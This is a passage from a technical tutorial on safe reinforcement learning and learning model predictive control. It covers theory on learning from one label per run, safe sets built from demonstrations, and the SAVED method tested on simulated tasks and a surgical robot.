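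With a cost of 1 per step until the goal, the best controller is the one that reaches the goal soonest on average. In practice, runs have a time limit, so a run that never reaches the goal has a total cost equal to the limit. Suppose one controller reaches the goal in 10 steps half the time and otherwise never does, while another always takes 60. With a limit of 100 steps, the unreliable controller has the lower average cost, 55 compared with 60. With a limit of 200, its average rises to 105, and the reliable controller is better. An engineer who shortens the limit to save computing time also lowers the cost of failure, probably without meaning to.

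### Different safety costs, identical labels

Seven candidate safety costs fit the run labels, and choosing the wrong one can be dangerous. For example, a cost of 1 for entering (2,0) and a cost of 1 for entering (3,0) both reject the straight run and accept the other two. But under the second cost, the robot can go right twice, up, right twice and down, which takes it straight over the laptop. This route has a learned safety cost of zero and takes six moves, the same as the best safe route.

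Repeating the same three runs any number of times would not help the learner, because all seven candidates predict the same labels for them. It needs a run on which the candidates disagree. For example, the robot could go right, up, right twice, down and right, which takes it through (1,0) and (3,0) but above the laptop at (2,0). Acceptance of this run would clear both cells and leave (2,0) as the only suspect.

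Some differences between safety costs don't matter. A cost of 1 per second out of lane with a limit of 10 allows the same runs as a cost of 2 with a limit of 20. Adding the cost when the robot leaves the laptop's cell, rather than when it enters, gives the same total for every run that doesn't end there. Gelo and colleagues prove that if two costs have the same total on *every possible* run, the same controllers stay within the budget and the same one is best. This holds for plain totals, but if later costs count for less, moving a cost to an earlier step increases its weight. The two costs that disagree about (2,0) and (3,0) match only on the *recorded* runs, so the result does not show that confusing them is harmless.

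A rare label also does not show how bad a breach was. A robot that presses slightly too hard on a patient's arm and one that presses with 3 kilonewtons get the same rejection. Near misses are not recorded either, so a drive in which the car passes a cyclist with five centimetres to spare is accepted. Even 100 acceptances in a row are compatible with a breach rate of nearly 3%.

A stop can also come later than the mistake that led to it. If a car enters a bend too fast and leaves the road two seconds later, the supervisor stops the run as it leaves the road, when steering may no longer help. An algorithm can search for earlier steps that tend to come before stops, but this finds statistical associations, not causes, as Gelo and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. If a car is always in the left lane before it crashes, driving in that lane may have contributed to the crashes, or the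 car may just have been overtaking. Shorter segments narrow the search but require more questions. For the learning method of Chirra and colleagues, only segments one step long guarantee that no safe state is blamed for an unsafe one.

### What theory promises from one signal per run

Researchers have worked out how many runs a learner needs when it receives a single number at the end of each run. The answer depends heavily on how that number relates to the run's individual steps.

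The easiest signal to learn from is a plain sum of per-step values. Efroni and colleagues assume that each state and action has its own average reward, and that the learner sees which states and actions a run contained and the total reward it earned. Each run then gives a linear equation. On the grid, with a count of breaches in place of the reward, the straight run shows that the counts for (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0) add up to 1. A run that enters only (1,0) and (3,0) from that group has a total of 0, so the breach must be at (2,0). When the totals are noisy, the algorithm uses least squares to find the per-step values whose totals come closest to the recorded ones.

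The usual measure of success in this theory is *regret*, the total reward that the learner misses over $K$ runs by not using the best controller from the beginning. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and runs of $H$ steps, Efroni and colleagues prove a regret of order $SAH\sqrt K$ when the dynamics are known, but the algorithm that achieves it is too slow to compute in general. For unknown dynamics, they give a practical algorithm with a regret of order

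$$S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K ,$$

as long as $SA$ is at least $H$. Regret that grows with $\sqrt K$ means the average shortfall per run shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. With a reward at every step, the best possible rate is $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Longer runs therefore cost an extra factor of $\sqrt H$, and large state spaces cost much more than that. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

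Chatterji and colleagues replace the total with a yes-or-no label. They describe each run by $d$ known features, collected in a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and assume that the probability of a "good" label is $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)})$ for some unknown weights $w$ whose length is at most $B$. Their first algorithm has a regret of order

$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3+B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt K ,$$

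apart from logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with $K$. The factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over all runs and all allowed weights, where $p$ is the probability of a good label, and it can be as large as $e^B$. If some run has a 1% chance of rejection, $\kappa$ is at least 101 and multiplies the last term by about 10. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the multiplier is at least 100. So the guarantee weakens exactly where a safety engineer would want it, when rejections are rare. It also weakens when the reviewer is very consistent, which seems more likely to be a flaw in the bound than a real disadvantage of good reviewers.

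The other factors are at least as large. With one feature for every combination of cell, move and step in an eight-step run on the grid, $d$ is 480 and $d^3$ is over 100 million. The result shows that learning from such labels is possible, but gives no reason to expect it to be quick. The first algorithm may also need too much computation to be practical. A computationally faster version needs features that add up over the steps and a guarantee that the learner can explore all of them. Its regret grows as $K^{2/3}$, so halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many runs instead of four.

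Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to problems with far too many states to list, where the learner has to approximate. They scale rewards so that a whole run earns at most 1, and show that about

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best controller. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the functions the learner chooses from, and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how hard it is for one set of data to cover everything that the possible controllers might do. This is within a factor of about $H$ of a standard algorithm that sees every reward. The proof assumes that the learner's functions can represent the true rewards and values, as well as the intermediate estimates that the algorithm computes.

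Their algorithm fits the per-step rewards and the cost-to-go together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and then treating them as fixed never succeeds in the worst case, however many runs the learner makes, because the learner can get stuck where its own runs provide no useful data. Similarly, a learner on the grid that decides (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0) are all forbidden will never enter them, so it will never find out that two of them are harmless.

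They also construct a problem with only two steps and known dynamics. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs suffice if the learner sees a reward at each step, but the number grows exponentially in $d$ if it sees only the total for each run, because the sum no longer has the structure that makes each reward easy to learn. End-of-run feedback may therefore not be enough even when runs are short.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data offline learning needs when the learner gets only one noisy but unbiased total reward for each recorded run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. If $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best controller visits a state and action and how often the data do, then about $CH^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough, and no algorithm can improve on the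 $H^4$. The corresponding lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their proof uses a hard example with deterministic dynamics, two actions and good coverage, so the extra factor of $H$ comes only from combining $H$ rewards into one total.

For runs of 1,000 steps and a controller within 1% of the maximum total, $\varepsilon$ is 10. Ignoring constants and taking $C$ as 1, the formulas give 10 million runs with per-step rewards and 10 billion with totals. Real problems usually have more structure than these worst cases, but doubling the length of a run quadruples the number of runs needed with totals and only doubles the number needed with per-step rewards.

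All of this concerns totals, whereas a safety label is usually positive only if *every* step was safe. Ren and Xie prove that with such labels, a learner may need a number of runs of order $2^H$, even with deterministic dynamics and $C\le 2$. A combination lock with $H$ two-position dials shows how this can happen. Each step of a run sets one dial, and the lock opens only if every dial is correct. If the recorded runs set the dials at random, every correct setting appears in half of them, so coverage looks excellent step by step. But only one run in $2^H$ opens the lock, and all the others get the same negative label. By their bound, getting the average shortfall in success probability below 1/8 takes more than 260,000 runs when $H$ is 20, and more than 280 trillion when $H$ is 50.

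They measure how badly labels identify the individual steps with the coefficient

$$\kappa_\mu=\sup_{r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\big]},$$

which is unrelated to the $\kappa$ above. The average $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is over the recorded runs, $r$ and $r'$ are two candidate descriptions of the steps, and $R(\tau;r)$ is the label that $r$ predicts for run $\tau$. A large value means that two descriptions can differ a lot at individual steps and still predict nearly the same labels. For the lock, two combinations that differ in one dial disagree about only two runs in $2^H$, so $\kappa_\mu$ is at least $2^{H-1}$. For the three runs on the grid, the costs for (2,0) and (3,0) predict identical labels, the denominator is zero and $\kappa_\mu$ is infinite. Where this coefficient and a second one, which measures how much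 detail survives when the algorithm plans backwards from the end of a run, are both moderate, Ren and Xie show that the number of runs grows only polynomially with $H$.

If the label counted the wrong dials, somebody who could choose the runs could turn one dial at a time, see whether the count rose or fell, and find the combination of a 20-dial lock in at most 21 runs. This is a reason to ask reviewers how many breaches they saw, when they can count them, instead of whether they saw any. A demonstration is even quicker, because an accepted run shows that every step in it is safe. One recording of somebody opening the lock therefore gives the learner the whole combination.

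## Improving on a safe demonstration when the dynamics are known

A planner can also fall back on a recording of a safe success. If it has an exact model of the dynamics, it can leave the recorded route to look for a faster one, as long as it can always get back to a state from which an earlier run finished the task. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) builds a method called *learning model predictive control* on this idea. The machine repeats the same task many times, stores every successful run, and uses the stored runs to plan the next one.

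### The safe set and the plan

The *sampled safe set* contains every state that a successful run has visited. If $x_t^i$ is the state at step $t$ of run $i$, and run 0 is the demonstration, the set after run $j$ is

$$\mathcal{SS}^j=\{x_t^i:\ t\ge 0,\ i\le j,\ \text{run } i \text{ reached the goal}\}.$$

Every state in this set comes with a recorded sequence of actions that leads from it to the goal without breaking a constraint. A state that merely satisfies the constraints itself may not qualify. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no safe run could pass through that state.

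Each state in the set also has a *minimum recorded cost-to-go*. This is the lowest task cost that any successful run paid from that state onwards:

$$Q^j(x)=\min_{(i,t):\,x_t^i=x}\ \sum_{k\ge t}\ell(x_k^i,u_k^i),$$

where $\ell(x,u)$ is the cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$. After the eight-move demonstration on the grid, the safe set contains the nine cells on its route, and $Q$ counts down from 8 at (0,0) to 0 at the goal.

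At every step of run $j$, the planner looks for the cheapest sequence of $N$ actions from the current state $x_0$:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+Q^{j-1}(x_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\ \ x_k\in\mathcal X,\ \ u_k\in\mathcal U,\ \ x_N\in\mathcal{SS}^{j-1}.$$

Here $f$ is the dynamics, and $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ are the allowed states and actions. The machine executes the first action and plans again. Only the last state of the plan has to lie in the safe set. The earlier states can be ones the machine has never visited, as long as they satisfy the constraints.

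### Why the planner never gets stuck

Suppose the robot has a valid plan of $N$ moves and makes the first one. Because the model is exact, the robot is now where the plan predicted, and the other $N-1$ moves are still valid. They end at $x_N$, which an earlier run passed through on its way to the goal. The planner can append the action taken there in the earlier run. The plan now ends at the next state of that run, which is also in the safe set, so the robot again has a valid plan of $N$ moves.

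At the start of the run, the first $N$ moves of the demonstration are a valid plan, so by induction the robot always has one. This property is called *recursive feasibility*. The robot stays safe because every move it makes is the first move of a plan that satisfies the constraints. The patched plan is only needed to prove that a valid plan exists, and the planner can choose a different one.

The same patched plan shows that the cost cannot rise from one run to the next. Let $V_t$ be the cost of the best plan at step $t$, including $Q$ at its end. The patched plan no longer includes the first move, which the robot has already paid for. Appending the recorded action adds nothing to the total, because $Q(x_N)$ already included its cost. Therefore

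$$V_{t+1}\ \le\ V_t-\ell(x_t,u_t).$$

Adding this up over the whole run shows that the run costs at most $V_0$. And $V_0$ is at most the cost of the previous run, because the planner could always copy that run's first $N$ moves and then follow the cheapest recorded route from there. If $J^j$ is the cost of run $j$, then

$$J^j\ \le\ V_0\ \le\ J^{j-1}.$$

If each move before the goal has a cost of 1, the argument also proves that the robot reaches the goal. $V_t$ falls by at least 1 with every move and cannot go below zero, so a robot whose first plan has a cost of 8 arrives within 8 moves. The proof doesn't require an efficient demonstration, so it also holds for one that takes 800 moves.

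### Planning on the grid

With a one-step horizon, every move has to end in the safe set. From (0,0), the robot can move only to (0,1), because no run has visited (1,0). From (0,1), it can move to (0,2) or back to (0,0), and moving to (0,2) has the lower cost. The robot follows the whole demonstrated route, at a cost of 8. This run adds no new cells to the safe set, so every later run has the same cost.

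A one-step planner can still remove some wasted moves. In the noisy 10-move demonstration, for example, the operator's slip put (1,1) in the safe set, so the planner can go straight from (0,1) to (1,1) and up to (1,2), which reduces the total to 8 moves. But it can only route through cells that some run has already visited.

With a four-step horizon, the best plan from (0,0) ends at (2,2), where the recorded cost-to-go is 4. The planned total is 8, no better than the demonstration. If the robot goes up to (0,1) and plans again, four moves to the right take it off the demonstrated path and along row 1 to (4,1), where it rejoins the path and the recorded cost-to-go is 1. The total from (0,1) is 5, compared with 7 on the demonstrated route. The robot then moves down to the goal, for a total of 6 from the start. (Several plans tie, but with this horizon all of them lead to a total of 6.) The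 safe set gains (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), and the recorded cost-to-go from the start falls to 6.

With a horizon of two or three, the planner's cost is 6 or 8, depending on how it breaks ties. If it prefers the recorded route whenever two plans have equal cost, its cost stays at 8.

The guarantee holds in all these cases, but it is only that no run will have a higher cost than the one before. A controller that repeats the demonstration forever satisfies it.

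Rosolia and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated car with the same kind of completion cost, 1 per step until arrival. The car had to travel 54 units around an elliptical obstacle, starting and finishing at rest, and could change its speed by at most 1 unit per step. The first run, found by brute-force search, took 39 steps. The next five took 21, 18, 17, 16 and 16. A separate solver that started from the 16-step run found nothing better nearby. By a rough count, the car could cover at most 49 units in 14 steps, so no controller could have finished in fewer than 15.

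### When the final run is optimal

To prove that the cost settles at the best possible value, Rosolia and Borrelli also assume that the horizon is longer than one step, that successive runs converge, and that the problem is strictly convex. In a convex problem, any state between two allowed states is also allowed. The proof also requires some slack along the final run, so that if any state is shifted slightly in any direction, the system can still reach it from the state before and go from it to the state after. Under these conditions, no other path from one state on the final run to a later one has a lower cost in the same number of steps. Without convexity, Rosolia and Borrelli expect only a local version of the result, in which no small change to the run would lower its cost. The grid isn't convex, because the laptop lies halfway between the allowed cells (1,0) and (3,0).

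Linear systems, where the next state is $Ax+Bu$ for fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, have a stronger theory and need much less computation. In the general method, the plan has to end exactly at one of the recorded points, so the planner must in effect choose among them one by one. Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, replaced the points with their *convex hull*, which also includes everything in between. If a state is an average of recorded states, the same average of the recorded actions leads to the same average of the next states, so the proof of feasibility still works. On a small test problem, the new version took 40 seconds to converge instead of two hours, and the cost fell from 57.20 to the optimum of 49.92 in both versions. (*Iterative Learning Economic Model Predictive Control* (2018) also avoids the slow search on this problem.)

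The shortcut relies on convex constraints. On the grid, the convex hull of the demonstrated route is the whole rectangle, including the laptop.

Rosolia and Borrelli also claimed that in the linear, convex case, any horizon longer than one step leads to the global optimum once the runs converge. Their own results already cast some doubt on this. From two of the starting points, a four-step horizon converged in 8 runs to the optimum, within rounding error. A two-step horizon took 44 and 74 runs from the same points and ended 0.1% and 0.4% above the optimum.

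Three years later, Rosolia, Lian and colleagues (2020) gave a counterexample in *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties*. The system has a position and a velocity, and the controller sets the acceleration. With an acceleration limit of 2, a horizon of three reached the optimum. With a limit of 1.5, a horizon of four still reached it, but a horizon of three settled on a slightly worse run and stayed there. In that run, the controller was at its acceleration limit at a point where the short plan could change nothing else, much like the one-step planner on the grid.

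Rosolia and colleagues replaced the earlier requirement of slack, which fails whenever an action is at its limit, with a condition called *linear independence constraint qualification*. It requires that, over a stretch of the run one step shorter than the horizon, none of the equations that hold there follow from the others. These equations include the dynamics, the fixed end points and any limits that the run has hit. In the failed case, seven equations applied to six unknowns, so they couldn't all be independent. They proved that where the condition holds, the cost falls strictly with every run until it reaches the optimum. An engineer can check the condition once the runs stop changing, and lengthen the horizon if it fails.

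### Dropping the premises one at a time

The proofs of feasibility and non-increasing cost assume that the dynamics are exact and deterministic, that every run starts in the same state, that the planner is given the constraints, and that one safe, successful demonstration is available.

Suppose the laptop is missing from the planner's constraints. With a four-step horizon, the planner finds a plan that goes straight to the goal for a cost of 4, and the robot drives over the laptop on its first run. Because the run reaches the goal, its cells, including (2,0), enter the safe set, and every later run also drives over the laptop. The cost has fallen from 8 to 4, as the theorem allows. The one-step planner avoids the laptop even without the constraint, because it never leaves the demonstrated route. A longer horizon lets the robot find improvements, but it also makes safety depend on a complete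 list of constraints.

Suppose the planner is given the laptop's location, but the demonstration is the straight run over it. The cell (1,0) is in the safe set, but the recorded action there leads onto the laptop at (2,0). If a one-step planner is barred from entering (2,0), its only recorded alternative from (1,0) is to go back to (0,0), so the robot moves back and forth between the two cells forever. A four-step planner goes round the laptop and finishes in 6 moves, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

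Without a successful run, the safe set is empty and there is no valid plan. Rosolia and Borrelli argue that a first success is often easy to get, since a race car, for example, can follow the track very slowly. For linear systems, Rosolia and colleagues show how to start without a successful run. Their algorithm begins with a safe set that contains only the goal. It finds the outermost states from which the planner can reach the set, simulates runs from those states, adds the results to the set and repeats. The search runs in simulation, so it puts no machine at risk, but it relies entirely on the model.

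Changing the start matters less. If a run begins at any state in the safe set, then by the same argument it will finish safely at no more than the recorded cost-to-go from that state. If it begins outside the set, the planner must be able to reach the set within $N$ steps. A one-step planner that starts at (1,0) has to go back to (0,0) first, for a total cost of 9. This is higher than the previous run's cost of 8, but the two runs did different tasks.

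The most demanding assumption is that the model is exact, though a single unknown number may be manageable. Rosolia and Borrelli repeated the car experiment without telling the controller the acceleration limit. The controller estimated the limit and corrected the estimate from the car's observed motion, and its objective penalized the remaining error. After seven runs it had found the limit and again took 16 steps. However, the planner applied the obstacle constraint to positions predicted with the estimated limit, so a bad estimate could in principle have put the real car somewhere other than predicted.

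Randomness is harder to deal with, and Rosolia and Borrelli say that disturbances void all the guarantees. Suppose a move to the right sometimes also drops the robot by one row. A right move from (1,1) can then end on the laptop. If the robot gets through row 1 without slipping, the run counts as a success, and (1,1) enters the safe set because the robot was lucky. A planner that allowed for slips would have to cross from column 1 to column 2 on row 2. Without a slip, that route takes at least 8 moves, so the demonstrator who looked slow may have been going as fast as was safe.

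### Linear systems with bounded disturbances

Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019), in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, extend the method to systems of the form

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where the disturbance $w_t$ can take any value in a known, bounded set. The matrices $A$ and $B$ must still be exact, and the constraints must be convex, which rules out steering round an obstacle.

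Visited states no longer form a safe set, because the recording covers only one sequence of disturbances. The robust method therefore calculates every state that the system could reach from each visited state over the next $N$ steps of the plan, under any possible disturbances. The new safe set is the convex hull of all these states and the previous safe set. At every state in the new set, the controller has an action that keeps the system in the set under every possible disturbance.

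The plan also becomes a list of rules that choose each action once the earlier disturbances are known, because a fixed list of actions cannot respond to them. The planner optimises these rules for the first few steps and uses a stored safe policy for the rest. The stored policy averages recorded actions in the same way as the convex hull averages states. The planner tries every switching point between the two, from 0 to $N$ steps, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Without the stored policy, appending one more action to the old plan could fail, because the simpler optimised rules may be unable to keep the system inside the safe set.

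With these changes, the controller satisfies the constraints at every step for every disturbance in the bounded set. The guarantee on cost is weaker because it gives an upper bound only for a run without disturbances. That bound does not increase as data accumulate, but the actual cost of a run with disturbances can increase.

In the numerical example, the state is again a position and a velocity. Disturbances of up to 0.1 can affect both, and the controller has to bring the system from position 5.656 to a small region around zero. The first run used a deliberately suboptimal robust controller and had a cost of 863.42. The cost fell to 827.96 on the next run and had settled at 827.94 by the fourth, about 4% below the first. Rosolia and colleagues calculated these costs for the disturbance-free system, so they don't measure how much a disturbed run improves.

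A second experiment did include disturbances. Over 12 runs from different starting points, the safe set grew until it reached the limits on the state. In 100 simulations with random disturbances, the final controller never broke a constraint and always reached the target region. This agrees with the theorem, but the disturbances came from the bounded set that the controller assumed, and real disturbances, such as gusts of wind, may be stronger.

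Planning requires a lot of computation even for this small system. The disturbance set has four corners, so the set of states reachable after $k$ steps can have $4^k$ corners. With a horizon of only three steps, choosing each action took 4.6 seconds on average. Using the stored safe policy alone took 5 milliseconds per action, and its cost was about 3% higher, so an engineer could run the full planner during training and the stored policy afterwards. The stored policy also reached the target region in all of another 1,000 simulations from random starts within the safe set.

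Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, also do not assume that $A$ and $B$ are known exactly. Their controller starts with a range for each unknown constant and rules out values that are inconsistent with the observed motion. It plans for all the remaining values, so the constraints hold as long as the true value of each constant was in its original range. The guarantee on cost becomes a bound on the long-run average cost.

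The controller was tested on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper, without being given the exact stiffness or damping. After 20 runs, its cost was 139 with a horizon of 18 and 140 with a horizon of 12. The best possible controller that knew the true constants had a cost of 135, and a robust controller that updated its model but didn't learn from past routes had a cost of 159 with a horizon of 25. With a horizon of six, however, the learning controller did worse than the robust one, ending at 161.

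Other work extends the method beyond linear systems. *SIT-LMPC* (2026) handles general nonlinear systems with random disturbances. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) replaces the list of recorded states with a region in which a trained function stays below a threshold. This region can include states that no run has visited, so the method needs evidence other than a recording that the controller can finish safely from them.

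## Learning with unknown dynamics when the cost marks only completion

Nobody has an exact model of the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot that laboratories use for experiments. Cables drive its arms, so the same command can leave an instrument in slightly different places. Thananjeyan and colleagues designed SAVED for robots like this. As in the exact method, a plan may leave the recorded routes if it ends in a state from which an earlier run finished the task. But SAVED has to estimate the dynamics, the cost-to-go and the safe set from data, and any of these estimates can be wrong.

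### What the user supplies

The task cost is the same as on the grid. A run succeeds if the machine is in the goal when time runs out and has broken no constraints.

The user also supplies the test for constraint violations. The planner applies this test to predicted states, so the test must be correct even in states the machine has never visited.

The demonstrations can come from a person steering the robot imprecisely by remote control, but all must be safe and successful. SAVED also assumes that all runs start from nearly the same state and have the same known goal, which suits repetitive jobs such as assembly or suturing.

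Under these assumptions, the controller learns from the sparse cost to finish the task and to do so sooner. The safety limit comes entirely from the user's test, so leaving the laptop out of that test has the same result as in the exact method.

In the experiments, a breach immediately ended the run, which counted as a failure. The run's states stayed out of the safe set, but its transitions still helped train the dynamics model, so the planner can get better at predicting when the machine will cross the limit. This training can't correct a misplaced limit, because the user supplies the test that detects breaches.

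### Learning the dynamics, the cost-to-go and the safe set

The dynamics model is an *ensemble* of five neural networks. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, so it can represent randomness in the machine itself, such as slack in the cables.

Each network trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. If a transition appears only once in a large data set, each network has about a 37% chance of training without it, so on average about two of the five networks miss it. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where there are plenty of data and to differ where there are few, and the planner treats these differences as extra uncertainty. They are a useful but not fully reliable sign of error, since five similar networks can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

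A second ensemble of five networks estimates the cost-to-go. It first trains on the demonstrations, where the true value at each state is the number of steps left until the goal. SAVED then uses *temporal-difference learning*, which moves the estimate for each visited state towards the cost of the step taken there plus the estimate for the next state. If a step costs 1 and the estimate for the next state is 5, the target is 6. The estimates therefore follow the current controller as it gets faster, whereas the exact method stores the lowest cost that any run has achieved.

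A real arm almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the safe set can't consist only of recorded points. SAVED includes every state within a distance α of some state on a successful run. Formally, it fits a density model whose kernel is flat within distance α and zero beyond it, and accepts any state with positive density. New successes enlarge the set. The algorithm can also delete old states, because the controller may no longer be able to finish from them.

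On the grid, after the eight-move demonstration, an α of 1 adds every unvisited cell except the laptop's, which is two cells from the nearest recorded one. The one-step planner, which could previously only repeat the demonstration, may now turn right at (0,1). The robot isn't guaranteed to be able to finish from (1,1), which was added only because it is near a recorded cell. An α of 2 would also add the laptop's cell, and then only the user's test would keep the robot out of it.

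Distance is a crude measure of similarity when a state includes speed. In some of the experiments below, a state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and α is 3. A state 3 units away in position from a recorded one is then as acceptable as a state in the same place with a velocity 3 units higher, though the faster machine may be unable to stop in time.

### Choosing an action

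At each step, the planner looks for the sequence of $H$ actions that solves

$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+H-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}C(x_{t+i},u_{t+i})+V(x_{t+H})\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+i+1}\sim f_\theta(x_{t+i},u_{t+i}),\quad \rho_\alpha(x_{t+H})>0,\quad P\big(x_t,\dots,x_{t+H}\in\mathcal X\big)\ge\beta .$$

Here $C$ is the completion cost, $V$ the learned cost-to-go, $f_\theta$ the learned dynamics, $\rho_\alpha$ the density model and $\mathcal X$ the set of states that pass the user's test. The last condition is a chance constraint, which requires the whole plan, not just each step, to stay within the limits with probability at least $\beta$.

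No formula gives the solution, so the planner searches by trial and error in simulation, using the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Sample many action sequences at random.
2. Simulate each sequence several times with the learned dynamics, and average the total cost, including the estimated cost-to-go from the final state.
3. Discard a sequence if more than a share 1 − β of its simulations contain a state that fails the user's test.
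4. Discard it as well if any of its simulations ends outside the safe set.
5. Shift the sampling distribution towards the best remaining sequences, and repeat.

The robot then carries out the first action of the best sequence and replans. After each run, the algorithm retrains the dynamics and cost-to-go networks on the data collected so far. It updates the safe set only if the run succeeded.

Suppose the planner simulates each sequence 20 times and β is 0.8. It rejects the sequence if five or more simulations break a constraint, or if even one ends outside the safe set. When β is below 1, SAVED therefore enforces staying close to past successes more strictly than it enforces the constraints.

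### Results in simulation

Thananjeyan and colleagues first tested SAVED on four navigation tasks. The controller pushes a simulated point mass towards a goal region with a radius of 1, against drag and random disturbances. For the demonstrations, the researchers steered the mass along a deliberately poor route for the first half of each run and then used a standard controller, with noise added throughout. The first task covers 100 units without obstacles. The second puts a large obstacle on the direct line to the goal, the third leaves a small channel through the obstacle, and the fourth surrounds the goal with an obstacle that has one narrow entrance. In the three tasks with obstacles, β was 1, so the controller rejected a plan if even one simulation of it ended in a collision.

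They compared SAVED with several other methods that used the same demonstrations:

- *Clone* is plain behaviour cloning.
- *PETSfD* plans with the same kind of learned dynamics and the same constraint check, but has no cost-to-go or safe set. It needs a horizon long enough to reach the goal.
- *PETSfD Dense* is the same planner with a dense cost. In the navigation tasks, this is the distance to the goal.
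- *SACfD* and *OEFD* are reinforcement learning algorithms that don't plan with a dynamics model. OEFD also penalises departures from the demonstrations. Neither method can check a plan for breaches, so the researchers gave them a very large cost for each one.

SAVED never broke a constraint in any of the navigation tasks. PETSfD, SACfD and OEFD also mostly avoided breaking constraints, but they made essentially no progress in the first 100 runs and never completed a task. SAVED also completed the tasks, which is more informative than its constraint record alone. It had a higher success rate than every other reinforcement learning method with a sparse cost, even when SACfD and OEFD had 10,000 runs.

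A version of SAVED without the safe set helps explain why. It could still complete the tasks because the learned cost-to-go gave it a direction, but it succeeded much less often, especially around obstacles. The demonstrations therefore both show the controller which way to go and mark places from which it can finish.

Only Clone and PETSfD Dense ever had a higher success rate than SAVED, and Clone never got faster than its demonstrations. PETSfD Dense found shorter routes than SAVED on the first and third tasks. It had more information because its cost measured distance to the goal, which is a good guide on open ground. In the third task, SAVED also struggled to find the best path because it had to stay near known routes. In the second task, distance is misleading for the same reason as on the grid, and SAVED learned much faster than all the other reinforcement learning methods, including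 PETSfD Dense.

Two further tasks had no safety constraints. In the *reacher* task, a simulated PR2 robot moves its seven-joint arm to a small target. In *pick and place*, a simulated Fetch robot lifts a block and carries it to a target. The researchers automated the gripper in the second task because the planner samples actions from a distribution with a single peak, which poorly suits a choice between opening and closing.

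For each task, the table gives the number of demonstrations, their mean cost, and the best costs that SACfD and OEFD achieved with 10,000 runs. The best costs are averages over three repetitions.

| Task | Demonstrations | Mean cost of demonstrations | SACfD, best cost | OEFD, best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, no obstacle | 50 | 73.9 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| Navigation, obstacle in the way | 50 | 67.9 | 21 | 21.7 |
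| Navigation, channel through the obstacle | 50 | 67.9 | 17.3 | 19 |
| Navigation, goal surrounded | 100 | 78.3 | 23.7 | 40 |
| Reacher | 20 | 94.6 | 9 | 60 |
| Pick and place | 100 | 34.4 | 6 | 6 |

On the navigation tasks, SAVED reached a similar cost within 100 runs. On the two robot tasks, it also learned faster than the alternatives, but Thananjeyan and colleagues report that SACfD and OEFD eventually did better. SAVED's main advantage is therefore that it needs few runs. This matters more on a physical robot than in simulation, where 10,000 runs may be feasible.

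The safe set made training much more stable in pick and place but did not help in the reacher task. The researchers suggest that the reacher task was too easy to need it. Another possible reason is that α was 15 in that task. If the joint angles are in radians, this is so large that the safe set probably excluded very little.

Each algorithm ran only three times per task. The success and constraint satisfaction rates are medians, with bars showing the lowest and highest values. The median stays the same however badly the worst run goes, so the bars matter at least as much. Three runs are enough to show the large differences on the navigation tasks, but they give little information about how often training goes badly wrong.

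### Tying a surgical knot

The hardest test was on the physical da Vinci robot. One arm wraps a thread around the other arm, which then moves down, grasps the loose end and pulls it through. SAVED controlled only the wrapping arm, and a hand-written controller moved the other. The 100 demonstrations also came from a hand-written controller and had a mean cost of 34.4.

The instrument had to stay within 1 cm of the demonstrated path. The goal was a region with a radius of 1 cm, and the robot could move the instrument by at most 1 cm per step during learning. Breaking the constraint ended the run, so the instrument was probably never commanded to go more than about 1 cm beyond the limit.

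SAVED succeeded in over 75% of the first 50 training runs, which took about an hour. The alternatives succeeded in less than 5%. After 15 runs, SAVED was finishing fairly consistently with a cost of about 22. In 20 trials after training, it tied the knot every time, though 20 trials are too few to establish a very low failure rate. Its mean cost in those trials was 21.9, about 36% fewer steps than the demonstrations took, and its maximum was 25.

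Thananjeyan and colleagues report occasional constraint breaches during training on the robot. With a success rate of just over 75%, up to 12 runs in 50 could have failed, either by breaching the constraint or by not reaching the goal. β was 0.8 here, so SAVED could choose plans that broke the constraint in up to a fifth of simulations.

Of the two main alternatives, PETSfD rarely broke the constraint but almost never finished the task, while SACfD almost always broke it and never finished. PETSfD used a β of 1 and a horizon of 20 steps, whereas SAVED used 0.8 and 10. A longer plan has more chances to leave a narrow tube, and with a β of 1 a single bad simulation is enough to reject it, so it is difficult to say how much of the gap between PETSfD and SAVED comes from the safe set and the cost-to-go.

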